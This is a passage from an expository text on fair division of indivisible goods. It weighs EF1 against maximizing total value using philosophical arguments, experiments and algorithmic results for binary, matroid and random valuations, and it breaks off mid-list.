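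An agent with nothing passes the EF1 test only if every other bundle contains at most one good that she values above zero. With $n$ agents there are $n-1$ other bundles, so if she values $n$ or more goods above zero, two of them must be in the same bundle and she fails. EF1 therefore rules out leaving anyone with nothing when there are more goods than agents and every agent values every good above zero. Caragiannis and colleagues describe EF1 as a rather minimal relaxation of envy-freeness that is still interesting when there are more goods than players.

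Even then, an agent who passes the EF1 test may have less than one who fails it. Suppose two sisters inherit a house and two lamps. The first values them at 98, 1 and 1, and the second at 96, 2 and 2. The greedy rule gives the house to the first sister and both lamps to the second, who gets 4 out of her 100. She passes because without the house her sister has nothing. Ann, with 10 out of 100, fails. The sisters can't divide the house, which accounts for most of the value, whereas Ben could give up one of his three candlesticks.

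*Envy-Freeness vs. Efficiency Revisited* raises the more basic objection that imagining a good away, as these tests do, does not remove anyone's actual envy. Gil still prefers Fay's bundle to his own, by 11 to 10, whatever the EF1 result. The paper recommends weighing envy alongside efficiency and the position of the worst-off agent. An easy way to do this is to report the EF1 result with the percentage of her own total value that each agent receives, which for the sisters would be 98% and 4%.

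## Whether a larger total can justify a smaller share

The greedy rule leaves Ann with 10 of her 100 points. Giving her one of Ben's three candlesticks would make the allocation EF1, but she would gain 30 points and Ben would lose 33. To call the greedy allocation unfair, we have to think that Ann's 30 points matter more than Ben's 33, perhaps because he already has 99.

### What the total can measure

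The case for the total is clearest when it measures something that matters in itself. Aziz and colleagues give the example of vaccines. If each person's value for a vaccine is proportional to her chance of surviving with it, the total is proportional to the expected number of survivors. Suppose a single dose would raise Hal's chance of survival by 30 percentage points or Ida's by 10. Giving it to Hal saves 0.2 more lives on average than giving it to Ida. Nobody has to compare Hal's feelings with Ida's, because both numbers are chances of survival.

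Their other example is a politician who hands out goods to win votes. If each person's value is the chance that she votes for him, the total is his expected number of supporters. This total is just as real, but only the politician has much reason to care about it.

If the allocation is repeated, each agent can also have a selfish reason to care about the total. Aziz and colleagues compare an allocation worth 3 to the first agent and 1 to the second with one worth 1 to the first and 5 to the second. If two people repeat the allocation daily and draw their roles at random each time, the first allocation gives each of them an average of 2 a day and the second gives each 3.

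This argument works only over many repetitions. On a single day, whoever draws the first role does worse under the second allocation. Over ten days, a person still does worse under it if she draws the first role at least seven times, which has a probability of about 17%. Over 100 days, the probability of doing worse is below one in 1,000. If the roles never change, one person gets 1 instead of 3 every day. The argument also doesn't apply to Ann and Ben, who will clear their parent's flat only once.

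### Choosing without knowing who one will be

The economist John Harsanyi argued in the 1950s that the total matters even for a single allocation. In his view, a moral judgment is the choice someone would make if she had an equal chance of being any of the people affected. A rational person facing uncertainty maximises her expected utility, which here is the average of everyone's utility, so she chooses the allocation with the largest total. With an equal chance of being Ann or Ben, she would expect 54.5 from the greedy allocation and 53 if one candlestick went to Ann.

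A cautious person might still prefer the second allocation, where the worst outcome is 40 instead of 10. Harsanyi answers that utilities already account for caution because they come from choices between gambles. If Ann is indifferent between getting a bundle for sure and an even chance of getting everything or nothing, that bundle has a utility of 50 on a scale from 0 to 100.

But the points Ann gives each good don't come from choices between gambles. Suppose she would rather have one candlestick for certain than a 50% chance of getting all four goods. Then its utility to her is above 50, although she gave it only 30 points. If both siblings' utilities were ten times the square root of their points, the greedy allocation would have a total utility of about 131, and moving one candlestick to Ann would raise it to about 144. Harsanyi's argument would then support the allocation that passes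 the EF1 test.

The philosopher John Rawls used a similar device, the veil of ignorance, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), but concluded that people behind the veil should make the worst position as good as possible. He held that they have no basis for assigning probabilities to the positions they might occupy. This rule, called maximin, also favours moving a candlestick to Ann, since no allocation gives the worse-off sibling more than 40.

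Harsanyi replied in 1975 with a case about an indivisible good. Two patients have pneumonia, and there is only enough antibiotic to treat one of them. One is otherwise healthy, while the other is dying of cancer and would live only a few months longer with the drug. Maximin requires giving the drug to the cancer patient, which Harsanyi thought plainly wrong. Rawls meant his principle for the basic institutions of a society, so the case counts mainly against using maximin to allocate medicines and estates.

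### The person who gets less from everything

In *On Economic Inequality* (1973), the economist Amartya Sen considered a person who, because of a disability, gets half as much welfare from any income as someone else. Suppose an income of $x$ gives the disabled person a welfare of $\sqrt{x}$ and the other person $2\sqrt{x}$, and they share a total income of 100. Maximizing their total welfare gives the disabled person 20 and the other 80. Their welfare is then about 4.5 and 17.9, compared with 7.1 and 14.1 under an equal split. Sen proposed requiring instead that a person who would have less welfare than another at every level of income receive more income.

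With additive values the effect is even stronger, and an agent who values every good half as much as another agent gets nothing.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gains more from anything it receives than other people lose by giving it up. Maximising total welfare would mean giving the monster everything.

Rawls objected to adding up welfare across people at all. Someone may sensibly accept a painful hour at the dentist to avoid a month of toothache, because the same person suffers the pain and enjoys the relief. Adding Ann's loss to Ben's gain treats them as one person, but his enjoyment of the candlesticks does nothing to make up for her not having them.

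*Justification of principles for healthcare priority setting* illustrates this difference with a case from the philosophers Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve. Jack has an even chance of developing a slight or a very severe impairment. He must choose in advance between a treatment that would cure the slight one and a treatment that would make the very severe one somewhat less severe. If both improvements matter equally to him, he can reasonably choose either treatment. Now suppose that one person will develop the slight impairment and another the very severe one. The two improvements are the same size as before, so adding up the benefits gives the same answer, but many people think that the worse-off person has the stronger claim.

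Utilitarians, who judge an outcome by its total welfare, have replies to all three objections. In Sen's case, the equal split raises the disabled person's welfare by 2.6 and lowers the other person's by 3.7, so someone with an equal chance of being either would choose the unequal split. A disabled person may also get much more than others from particular goods, such as a wheelchair. And since most things are worth less to people who already have plenty of them, maximising the total usually favours spreading them out. Assuming additive values rules out this effect, so a very lopsided greedy allocation may be a sign that the values aren't additive.

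In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit replied to Nozick that we cannot imagine a life worth millions of ordinary lives, so our intuitions about the utility monster prove little. This reply is a weaker defence of the greedy rule, which would give every good to an agent who valued each one only 1% more than anyone else did.

The reply to Rawls is that we sometimes have to count people. If a lifeboat can reach either five people or one, someone who refuses to add up different people's losses has no obvious reason to save the five, and some philosophers would toss a coin. *The Intensive Care Lifeboat* reports a survey in which the overwhelming majority of respondents sent the boat to the larger number. But everyone in the lifeboat case stands to lose the same thing. Someone could save the five and still doubt that 33 more points for Ben, who has 66 without them, matter more than 30 for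 Ann, who has 10.

### Comparing one person's points with another's

These arguments about totals hold only if Ann's points and Ben's points measure the same thing. In the 1930s, the economist Lionel Robbins doubted that comparing one person's welfare with another's has a scientific basis. Harsanyi answered that people make such comparisons all the time, for example when they give a spare concert ticket to the friend who would enjoy it more.

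*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that envy tests need no common measure of happiness. Maximin needs one because we can't identify the worse-off person without it. Doubts about comparing people's happiness therefore weaken the case for a better minimum as much as the case for a larger total.

Normalising seems to offer a solution. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) describes the general method, relative utilitarianism, which rescales each person's utility so that her worst alternative counts as 0 and her best as 1, then adds the results. For an estate with additive values, the worst outcome is getting nothing and the best is getting everything, so this is the 100-point rule with a different unit.

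Several economists have derived relative utilitarianism from axioms. Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens did so in 1999 without assuming that utilities are comparable between people. But they assumed that the alternatives include the best and worst that could happen to each person. The possible ways to divide the contents of a flat include nothing nearly that good or bad, so giving Ann and Ben equal totals remains an assumption.

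Normalising also makes the allocation depend on which goods are in the flat. Suppose there is also a vase that Ann doesn't want and Ben values at 25 on his old scale. His values now sum to 125, so after rescaling each candlestick is worth 26.4 to him and the vase 20. Ann's values stay the same, and her 30 for each candlestick now beats his 26.4. She gets the armchair and all three candlesticks, and Ben gets only the vase. His total falls from 99 points to 20, although neither of them feels any differently about the candlesticks.

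*Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utities* gives a reason to normalise that doesn't depend on comparing one person's welfare with another's. If an allocation reaches 80% of the greatest normalised total, no other allocation can give every agent more than 1.25 times as much as she has, because the total would then exceed its maximum. Multiplying one agent's values by a constant doesn't change these ratios, so the guarantee holds in any units. But the guarantee doesn't protect Ann individually, because an allocation that leaves her with nothing can still satisfy it.

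### Benefits the recipients do not feel

Sometimes the total consists of benefits to other people. *Fair Division with Social Impact* (Flammini, Greco and Varricchio, 2024) models agents who each have their own value for each good, while society gets a separate benefit that depends on who receives it. For example, a government might assign green strategies to companies that care about profit, while the public gains from lower emissions. Giving each good to the agent whose receiving it benefits society most maximises the total, but the agents judge fairness by their own values.

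Requiring EF1 can then greatly reduce the impact. Suppose four companies value each of twelve projects at 1, but only the first would produce any public benefit, worth 1 per project. Giving it all twelve produces an impact of 12. EF1 requires each company to get three, so the impact falls to 3. In the same example with $n$ companies and enough projects, EF1 can reduce the impact by a factor of $n$.

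When all agents have identical values, the loss is never greater than this. If we take any EF1 allocation and pass the bundles around until each agent has held each bundle once, we get $n$ allocations, all of them EF1. Their impacts add up to what we would get if every agent could have all the goods, which is at least the maximum. So the best of the $n$ allocations reaches at least $1/n$ of the maximum. For additive values in general, Flammini and colleagues guarantee only a fraction on the order of $1/n^2$ under EF1, but $1/n$ under the weaker conditions EF2 and PROP1.

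The conflict goes away if the agents are what they call socially aware. Such an agent doesn't object to another's bundle if the other agent does more good with it than she would. With $s_i$ for agent $i$'s impact, her envy of $j$ counts only if

$$v_i(A_i)<v_i(A_j)\quad\text{and}\quad s_i(A_j)\ge s_j(A_j).$$

Flammini and colleagues prove that there is always an allocation with the greatest impact that is envy-free up to one good in this sense, and they give a fast way to find one. In any allocation with the greatest impact, no agent would have more impact than $j$ with any good in $j$'s bundle. Agent $i$ can therefore match $j$'s impact with that bundle only if the two tie on every good in it. So envy counts only when the agents tie on the whole envied bundle, and those goods can move between them without reducing the total impact.

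Defining impact as the recipient's own value assumes an answer to the ethical question. Ben's candlesticks are worth 99 to him and 90 to Ann, so under this definition her envy doesn't count and the greedy allocation passes. It would pass even if Ben valued them only slightly more than Ann does.

The justification also depends on everyone accepting it. *Dividing Indivisible Items for the Benefit of All* (Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues, 2025) shows that if even one agent isn't socially aware, there may be no allocation with the greatest impact that everyone considers fair. There may also be none if agents accept someone else having a bundle they envy only when the proportional gain in impact exceeds what they would gain by having it.

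If no agent is socially aware, deciding whether a greatest-impact allocation can be EF1 is NP-complete even with two agents. A quick procedure works when the total consists of the two agents' own values, but it fails here because both agents can envy each other. In the proof of Deligkas and colleagues, each agent has to receive a good that is worthless to her and valuable to the other. EF1 lets each agent ignore one good in the other's bundle, and each uses this up on the good she values there. The two agents must then split the remaining goods into halves of exactly equal value, which is a classic hard problem.

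*Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment that gives some evidence about how socially aware people are. Participants were asked to imagine that they were pirates sharing treasure, and some could swap bundles with another pirate. Selfishness was the main motive for swapping, but participants made selfish swaps less often when they knew more about how the others valued the goods.

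### What people choose when asked

Other experiments put people in the position of the person making the allocation. Herreiner and Puppe (2007), in *Distributing Indivisible Goods Fairly*, asked 267 students at the University of Bonn to choose the fairest allocation in up to ten hypothetical problems. Each person's values summed to 100, and the students could throw goods away. In most of the problems, they acted as impartial arbiters. One problem had four goods and three people, and these were the most common choices that used every good:

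| Values received by the three people | Total | Lowest value | Share of students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45, 45, 45 | 135 | 45 | 26.2% |
| 47, 48, 43 (envy-free) | 138 | 43 | 26.2% |
| 47, 45, 52 | 144 | 45 | 12.7% |
| 47, 93, 20 (greedy rule) | 160 | 20 | 9.0% |

The students did not object to the greedy allocation when it was balanced. In another problem it gave the three people 52, 48 and 51, and half of the students who saw that problem chose it.

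Participants didn't simply favour the best minimum either. In a problem with two recipients, giving out all three goods could leave the recipients with 49 and 53, the greatest total and the best minimum. Only 23.2% of participants chose this, while 70.4% threw away a good worth 5 to each recipient, leaving them with 49 and 48. Arbiters dividing real heirlooms might be less willing to throw one away.

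Nearly all the students who explained their choices by a procedure said they gave each person the good she valued most. Very few used the greedy rule, which gives each good to the person who values it most.

Answers may also differ between countries. Schokkaert, Devooght and colleagues (2007), in *Allocating an indivisible good*, gave a questionnaire to students in Belgium, Burkina Faso and Indonesia. The Belgians were the most inclined to equalise resources, the Burkinese gave great weight to innate capacities, and the Indonesians focused on what people actually produced.

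In *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020) tested the total against the minimum more directly. Participants, 33 to 36 in each version of the experiment, chose one drink for a hotel manager to serve to two guests. Each participant saw 20 tables showing how much the guests would enjoy each of four drinks. In one table, the drink with the greatest total gave the guests 15 points between them, but one guest got only 4. Another drink had a total of 13 and gave each guest at least 5.

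The researchers fitted a model that weighted four possible aims, including the greatest total and the best minimum. They fitted one set of weights to all the participants in each version. In the four versions where participants were not guests, the best minimum got all the weight. In the fifth, participants were told that they were one of the guests but not which one, and the weights were 0.52 for the best minimum and 0.48 for the greatest total.

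Harsanyi treats dividing goods among people as a kind of gamble, and people's choices about the two seem to be related. *Economics of the community mechanism* describes an experiment by Tatsuya Kameda and colleagues in which participants divided money among three other people and also chose lotteries for themselves. Those who favoured the largest total for others tended to choose riskier, more profitable lotteries, while those who favoured the largest minimum share often chose the lottery whose worst outcome was least bad.

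## When one allocation can have both the greatest total and EF1

The choice between a larger total and a fairer split arises only when no optimal allocation is EF1. For some kinds of values, at least one optimal allocation is always EF1. For others, at least one very probably is if there are enough goods. An executor who recognises one of these cases doesn't need to decide whether Ann's 30 points matter more than Ben's 33.

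### Goods that each person either wants or doesn't

Suppose each agent values each good at 1 if she wants it and 0 if she doesn't, as on a form with a tick box for each good. The greedy rule gives each good that anyone wants to someone who wants it, so the total is the number of goods that at least one agent wants, which is the greatest possible. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues point out in *Fair Division with Binary Valuations* that an allocation here is Pareto optimal exactly when it has the greatest total. If someone holds a good she doesn't want, giving it to someone who wants it makes that person better off and no one worse off.

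When several agents want the same good, they tie for it, so fairness depends entirely on how we break ties. It is enough to give each good to an agent who has the fewest goods so far among those who want it. We can leave out the goods that nobody wants.

To see that the result is EF1, suppose Ann envies Ben at the end. Ben must hold at least one good that Ann wants. Let $g$ be the last such good he received.

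- Both of them wanted $g$ and Ben got it, so at that moment he had no more goods than Ann.
- Apart from $g$, every good in his final bundle that Ann wants was already in his hands by then. She therefore values his bundle without $g$ at no more than the number of goods he had.
- Ann wants everything she holds, and she has lost nothing since. So she values her own bundle at no less than Ben's without $g$.

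This argument does not depend on the order of the goods, so the rule works even when future goods are unknown. Martin Aleksandrov and three co-authors studied the rule in 2015 for a food bank that must pass on each donation as it arrives. They called it Balanced Like and broke remaining ties at random.

The rule can still produce a more lopsided result than necessary. Suppose Ann and Ben both want a book, and only Ann wants a lamp. If the rule allocates the book first and breaks the tie in Ann's favor, she gets both goods and Ben gets nothing. The allocation is EF1 because Ben would not envy Ann if the book were removed from her bundle. But giving Ben the book would leave them with one good each, and the total would still be 2.

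If all the goods are available from the start, we can correct this afterwards. Halpern and colleagues draw an arrow from one agent to another whenever the first wants a good that the second holds. They then look for a chain of arrows from one agent to another who has at least two more goods. Passing one good back along each arrow gives the agent at the start one more good and the agent at the end one fewer. Everyone in between gives up a good she wants and receives another, so the total stays the same. In the example, the chain is a single arrow from Ben to Ann, so Ann gives Ben the book.

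When no such chain remains, the allocation is leximin, which means the worst-off agent has as much as possible, then the second worst-off, and so on. Halpern and colleagues also prove that if the rule breaks the remaining ties by a fixed order of the agents, no group can benefit all its members by misreporting. The theorem that an honest and Pareto optimal rule must be a dictatorship therefore does not apply to yes-or-no values, though it does once agents can choose among three values.

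These results also require the values to stay at 0 and 1. Suppose Ann ticks three of four goods and Ben ticks all four. If we normalise each person's values to total 100 points, Ann values each good she ticked at 33⅓ and Ben values every good at 25, so the greedy rule gives Ann her three goods and Ben only the fourth. Ben values his bundle at 25 and Ann's at 75, or 50 with one good removed, so the allocation is not EF1. Without normalising, and with ties going to Ann, the fewest-goods rule gives them two goods each.

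### Goods with an agreed price

The same idea works when goods differ in value but everyone who wants a good values it equally. For example, the heirs might accept a valuer's price for each object and say only which objects they want. Camacho, Fonseca-Delgado and colleagues (2023) call such values generalised binary in *Generalized binary utility functions and fair allocations*. Their rule gives each good to an agent who wants it and breaks ties in favour of the agent whose bundle is worth least so far. The resulting allocation is optimal and EF1, whatever order the goods are allocated in.

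The earlier proof needs only one change: comparing the worth of the bundles instead of the number of goods. When Ben received $g$, his bundle was worth no more to him than Ann's was to her. Ann values each of his goods either as much as he does or at zero, so his bundle was worth no more to her than to him.

If we hand out the goods from most to least valuable, the allocation is also EFX, provided we only consider removing goods that the envious agent wants. The last good Ben received that Ann wants is then the least valuable one she wants in his bundle, so removing any other good she wants would take away at least as much value.

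The guarantee depends on unwanted goods being worth exactly nothing. Suppose Hal, Ida and Jo each value a clock at 10. Hal values each of two vases at 5, and the other two heirs value each vase at 1 instead of 0. Every optimal allocation gives Hal both vases, and the clock can go to any of the three, so at least one of Ida and Jo gets nothing. That heir values each of Hal's vases at 1 and would still envy him if one were removed, so no optimal allocation is EF1.

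### When one more good may add nothing

A yes-or-no value can also depend on what the agent already holds. For example, a student may want either of two courses but be unable to take both because they meet at the same time. Her values are matroid rank values if they are submodular, meaning that goods have diminishing returns, and each added good is worth 0 or 1. The name comes from matroids, mathematical structures that generalise the independence of vectors.

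*Finding Fair and Efficient Allocations When Valuations Don't Add up* (Benabbou, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of public housing. Each agent is a group of people, and its value for a set of flats is the largest number of its members who could each get a different suitable flat from that set.

Breaking ties well is no longer enough, because the greedy rule may fail to reach the greatest total. Suppose three students each have room for one more course, and one seat is left in each of three courses. Kay can take art or biology, Lou can take biology or chemistry, and Max can take only art. If Kay gets the art seat and Lou gets the biology seat, Max gets nothing and the chemistry seat stays empty, so the total is 2 when it could be 3.

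Benabbou and colleagues prove that an optimal EF1 allocation nevertheless always exists, and they find one in two stages. They first compute an optimal allocation with a standard matroid algorithm and set aside any good that adds nothing for its holder. Each agent's value is now the number of goods she holds. Then they repeat the following step for as long as some agent $i$ would still envy another agent $j$ after the removal of any one good from $j$'s bundle:

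1. Find a good in $j$'s bundle that would add 1 to $i$'s value.
2. Move it from $j$ to $i$.

Such a good must exist, because if none of $j$'s goods added anything to $i$'s bundle, diminishing returns would mean that all of them together added nothing. Then $i$ could not value $j$'s bundle above her own. The move lowers $j$'s value by 1 and raises $i$'s by 1, so the total doesn't change.

To see that the moves must end, note that $i$ envies $j$ even without one of $j$'s goods, and a bundle is never worth more than the number of goods in it. So $j$ has at least two more goods than $i$. If $i$ has $x$ goods and $j$ has $y$, the move changes the sum of the squares of the agents' values by

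$$(x+1)^2+(y-1)^2-x^2-y^2=2(1+x-y)\ \le\ -2.$$

This sum starts at no more than $m^2$ for $m$ goods and can't fall below zero, so there are at most $m^2/2$ moves.

Viswanathan and Zick (2022), in *Yankee Swap*, reach an even more balanced allocation without a separate matroid algorithm. They named their procedure after a party game in which players may take each other's presents. It works as follows:

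1. Put all the goods in a common pile, with every agent in the game.
2. Choose the agent in the game who has the fewest goods, breaking ties by a fixed order of priority.
3. Look for a way to give her one more useful good. She may take it from the pile or from another agent. An agent who loses a good must replace it in the same way, until someone takes a good from the pile.
4. If there is such a chain, carry it out. If not, the agent leaves the game and keeps her goods.
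5. Repeat from step 2 until nobody is left in the game.

If the students go in the order Kay, Lou, Max, Kay might take the art seat and Lou the biology seat. Max can use only the art seat, so he takes it from Kay. Kay then takes Lou's biology seat, and Lou takes the chemistry seat from the pile. Each student now has one seat and no room for another, so all three leave the game.

To find a chain, Viswanathan and Zick draw an arrow from one good to another if the holder of the first could exchange it for the second without loss. They then take the shortest route from a good that would help the chosen agent to a good in the pile. The agents can always make all the exchanges on the shortest route, whereas a longer one may require the same agent to make two exchanges that she could make separately but not together.

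Each round removes either a good from the pile or an agent from the game, so with $n$ agents and $m$ goods there are at most $n+m$ rounds. The example with three students takes all six.

The procedure is fair because the agents still receiving goods never differ by more than one good. If an agent leaves with $k$ goods, nobody else has more than $k+1$ at that point. Anyone holding a good the departing agent could use cannot gain more goods either, because otherwise that person could have given it to the departing agent and taken another in its place.

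For every $k$, the $k$ worst-off agents in the final allocation together have at least as much value as the $k$ worst-off agents in any other allocation. Taking $k$ to be the number of agents shows that the total is also as large as possible. Moshe Babaioff and two co-authors had already proved that such allocations exist for matroid rank values and are EFX, and that a rule can choose among them so that no agent gains by lying. They also showed that if the order of priority is drawn at random, no agent envies another before the draw. Their algorithm was much slower.

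Viswanathan and Zick's *A General Framework for Fair Allocation under Matroid Rank Valuations* (2022) changes step 2 to handle agents with unequal claims. Each agent has a weight, for example 2 for final-year students and 1 for everyone else, and the next turn goes to the agent whose number of goods divided by her weight is smallest. The total is still the greatest possible, but we would now expect similar numbers of courses only among students of equal weight.

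Course timetables can also produce values that are not matroid rank. Suppose course A runs from 9 to 11, B from 10 to 12 and C from 11 to 1. For a student who holds only a seat in B, a seat in C adds nothing, because she can attend only one of them. If she holds seats in A and B, a seat in C adds 1, because she can now attend A and C. The seat adds more to the larger bundle, so her values lack the diminishing returns that matroid rank values must have. Viswanathan and Zick found that this problem doesn't arise at their own college, where if one course clashes with a second and the second clashes with a third, the first also clashes with the third. Timetables with fixed slots that don't overlap have this property.

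### Many goods with random values

When values can be any numbers, no such guarantee is possible, as Ann and Ben's candlesticks show. But the greedy allocation may still be fair in most cases. Researchers study how often it is fair by drawing each agent's value for each good at random.

Suppose two agents' values for each good are drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. The higher of the two values averages 2/3 and the lower averages 1/3. Each agent wins about half the goods and, on average, values them twice as highly as the goods she loses. This ratio is the same for any number of agents. With 20 agents, the goods an agent wins are worth about 0.95 each to her, and the goods others win are worth about 0.48 each to her.

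She is therefore unlikely to envy another agent unless that agent wins roughly twice as many goods. This becomes less likely as the number of goods grows, because the ratio between the numbers won by different agents gets closer to 1. Manurangsi and Suksompong (2018), in *When Do Envy-Free Allocations Exist?*, report that John Dickerson and four co-authors made this argument precise in 2014. With $n$ agents, once the number of goods is a large enough multiple of $n\log n$, the greedy allocation is envy-free with probability approaching 1 as $n$ grows.

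Manurangsi and Suksompong show that the greedy rule does not work with many fewer goods. Each good is equally likely to go to any agent, so allocating the goods is like repeatedly drawing one of $n$ coupons at random. It takes about $n\log n$ draws to get every coupon. With fewer goods than that, some agent is likely to get nothing.

For 20 agents, $n\log n$ is about 60. The chance that a given agent wins none of $m$ goods is $0.95^m$, so the expected number of agents who get nothing is $20\times 0.95^m$:

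| Goods | Expected number of agents with nothing |
|---|---|
| 20 | 7.17 |
| 40 | 2.57 |
| 60 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.12 |

With 60 goods, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 agents gets nothing. The allocation then fails EF1, because there are more goods than agents and every agent values every good above zero.

A different method can find an envy-free allocation with far fewer goods. Manurangsi and Suksompong prove that if the number of goods is a multiple of $n$, and at least $2n$, an envy-free allocation very probably exists when $n$ is large. In the simplest version, with at least three goods per agent and values spread evenly from 0 to 1, they look for an allocation that gives everyone the same number of goods and gives each agent only goods she values at $1-2\log n/n$ or more. Each agent then values every good in her own bundle at close to 1, and she is unlikely to value every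 good in someone else's bundle as highly.

This method's total falls short of the greatest possible by at most a fraction $2\log n/n$, or about 1.4% for 1,000 agents, because no good can contribute more than 1. But if the number of goods is far from a multiple of $n$, envy-free allocations usually don't exist unless there are nearly as many goods as the greedy rule needs.

In practice, the greedy rule may need many more than $n\log n$ goods to be envy-free. In a simulation in Bai and Gölz's *Envy-Free and Pareto-Optimal Allocations for Agents with Asymmetric Random Valuations* (2021), ten agents with the same distribution of values shared 500 goods. The greedy allocation was envy-free only 87% of the time, even though $n\log n$ is about 23 for ten agents.

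### Goods that differ from one another

People tend to value some goods more than others, and most heirs would value a piano above a lamp. Kale, Kulkarni and Garg (2025), in *Fairly Dividing Non-identical Random Items*, give each good its own distribution, from which every agent draws a value. They prove that the greedy allocation is still envy-free with high probability once there are enough goods, and the number needed again grows roughly in proportion to $n\log n$.

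The reason is much the same as before. Each agent is equally likely to win any given good, whether the piano or the lamp, and the agent who wins it values it more, on average, than an agent who doesn't. Over many goods, these differences add up to a comfortable margin in favour of each agent's own bundle. A single house among a few dozen lamps could still cause envy, because the result relies on many goods to average out the luck.

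Kale and colleagues also show that it is enough to ask a random sample of agents about each good and give the good to whoever in the sample values it most. When the values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a sample of about $20\log m$ agents is enough, with high probability, to reach 90% of the greatest total and to give each agent a bundle she values at 80% or more of any other. With 1,000 agents and 10,000 goods, this means asking roughly 184 agents about each good.

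### Agents whose values have different ranges

The equal chances disappear if one agent tends to state higher values than another. Suppose Ann's values spread evenly from 0 to 1 and Ben's from 0 to 2. If Ann values a good at $x$, Ben's value is lower with probability $x/2$. So the average amount that each good adds to Ann's value for her own bundle is

$$\int_0^1 x\cdot\frac{x}{2}\,dx=\frac16.$$

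Her average value for a good is 1/2, so each good adds 1/3 on average to her value for Ben's bundle. With 600 goods, she expects to value her own bundle at 100 and Ben's at 200. No good is worth more than 1 to her, so removing 50 goods from Ben's bundle would not close a gap of 100. The expected gap grows with the number of goods, so for any fixed $k$ the greedy allocation almost certainly fails EFk when there are enough goods.

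Doubling Ann's values would put the two agents on the same footing. Bai and Gölz generalise this by finding a multiplier $\beta_i$ for each agent such that all agents are equally likely to have the highest value after rescaling. If $u_i$ is a value drawn from agent $i$'s distribution, the multipliers must satisfy

$$\Pr\Big[\beta_i u_i=\max_j \beta_j u_j\Big]=\frac1n\quad\text{for every agent } i.$$

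They prove that such multipliers always exist, and they approximate them by starting with a multiplier of 1 for everyone. In each round, they slightly raise the multiplier of every agent whose chance of winning is at most $1/n$, which raises those agents' chances and lowers everyone else's. The rounds continue until all the chances are close enough to $1/n$. Each good then goes to the agent with the highest rescaled value.

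Normalising each agent's total is a natural way to choose multipliers, and with many goods it would work for Ann and Ben. Bai and Gölz show that it isn't always enough. Suppose Nan values nine of ten goods at 45 each and the tenth at 95, while Oli values each of the ten at 50. Both totals are 500. The greedy rule gives Nan only the tenth good, which she values at 95, and gives Oli the other nine, which she values at 405.

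Multiplying Nan's values by 10/9 makes her tie with Oli on the nine ordinary goods, so she can get four of them and he can get five. Nan values her bundle at 275 and Oli's at 225, and Oli values both bundles at 250, so neither envies the other. The total in the original points falls from 545 to 525.

The multipliers rescale the agents' values so that one allocation is EF1 and has the greatest rescaled total, which makes it Pareto optimal. That allocation may not have the greatest total in the original units. Whether the lost 20 points matter depends on whether there was any reason to trust those units.

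The method also needs each agent's values to cover an unbroken range. Bai and Gölz give an example in which one agent's values are spread evenly from 1/4 to 3/4, and the other's are equally likely to fall below 1/4 or above 3/4. Each agent already wins half the goods on average. But the first agent wins a good exactly when the other's value for it is low, whatever her own value, so the goods she wins are worth no more to her on average than those she loses. She therefore has no margin against bad luck, however many goods there are.

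Even when the conditions hold, envy-freeness can require many goods. Bai and Gölz tested the method on ten agents with different distributions. It produced an envy-free allocation in 67% of cases with 500 goods and in 99% with 2,000. Having the agents take turns reliably produced an envy-free allocation with 100 goods, but that allocation was almost never Pareto optimal.

### When EF1 rules out even Pareto optimality

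If no optimal allocation is EF1, we might settle for one that is Pareto optimal and EF1. Caragiannis and colleagues proved that such an allocation always exists when values are additive, and asked whether the same is true when values are submodular. In July 2026, Mackenzie and Suzuki proved in *When One Good Is Not Enough* that it is not.

Their example has two agents and eight goods, three of type A and five of type B. Goods of the same type are interchangeable. Both agents' values rise quickly and then level off: any four goods are worth at least 18, and no bundle is worth more than 24. (These figures are six times those in the original example, which makes them whole numbers.)

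An allocation of these goods is EF1 only if each agent gets four. There are four ways to do this, and for each of them some uneven split is better for both agents:

| First agent's four goods | Values of the two agents | First agent's goods in a better split | Values of the two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 B | 21, 23 | 1 A, 2 B | 22, 24 |
| 1 A, 3 B | 23, 21 | 5 B | 24, 22 |
| 2 A, 2 B | 23, 21 | 5 B | 24, 22 |
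| 3 A, 1 B | 19, 23 | 1 A, 2 B | 22, 24 |

The better splits fail the EF1 test. Suppose the first agent gets one A and two B, which she values at 22, and the second agent gets the other two A and three B. Whichever good we remove from the second agent's bundle, the first agent values the remaining four at 23, so she is still envious. If the first agent instead gets all five B goods, the second agent has three goods worth 22 and values any four of the first agent's goods at 23, so the second agent is still envious after one good is removed.

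For any EF1 allocation in this example, some other allocation raises both agents' values by at least a factor of 24/23, or about 4%. An executor who insisted on EF1 here would have to reject an exchange that both heirs wanted.

If agents have identical submodular values, any leximin allocation is both EF1 and Pareto optimal. But Mackenzie and Suzuki found another example in which no allocation has both properties, even though the two agents' values are the same except that two goods are swapped.

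They also found that, for a large class of values, an allocation that is both EF1 and Pareto optimal exists for any number of agents. In this class, each good is worth the same to every agent who can use it, but agents differ in which goods they can use together, with limits like those in the matroid rank case. Maximising the total is a stronger requirement than Pareto optimality. Mackenzie and Suzuki give a two-agent example from this class in which no EF1 allocation maximises the total, even when one agent's value is given more weight than the other's.

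The possible loss is larger for subadditive values, which require only that two bundles together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values. In some cases with two agents, every EF1 allocation can be replaced by another allocation that multiplies both agents' values by a factor as close as we like to $\sqrt2$, a gain of about 41%. The loss needn't be larger, because two agents with subadditive values always have an EF1 allocation that no other allocation improves for both by a factor of more than $\sqrt2$.

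## Finding the best fair allocation and what it costs

An executor whose case fits none of these patterns needs to find out whether any optimal allocation is EF1 and, if none is, which EF1 allocation has the greatest total. For Ann and Ben we can work this out by hand. The only optimal allocation is not EF1, and the fix that lowers the total least is to give Ann one candlestick. The greatest EF1 total is then 106, compared with 109 under the greedy rule.

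With more heirs and goods, we would use a computer to find the best EF1 allocation. Any method that finds the best EF1 total also shows whether some optimal allocation is EF1, because we can compare that total with the greedy one. But this yes-or-no question is sometimes much easier to answer on its own.

### Is any optimal allocation EF1?

For two agents, Aziz and colleagues answer the question with a small addition to the greedy rule:

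1. Give each good that the agents value differently to the one who values it more.
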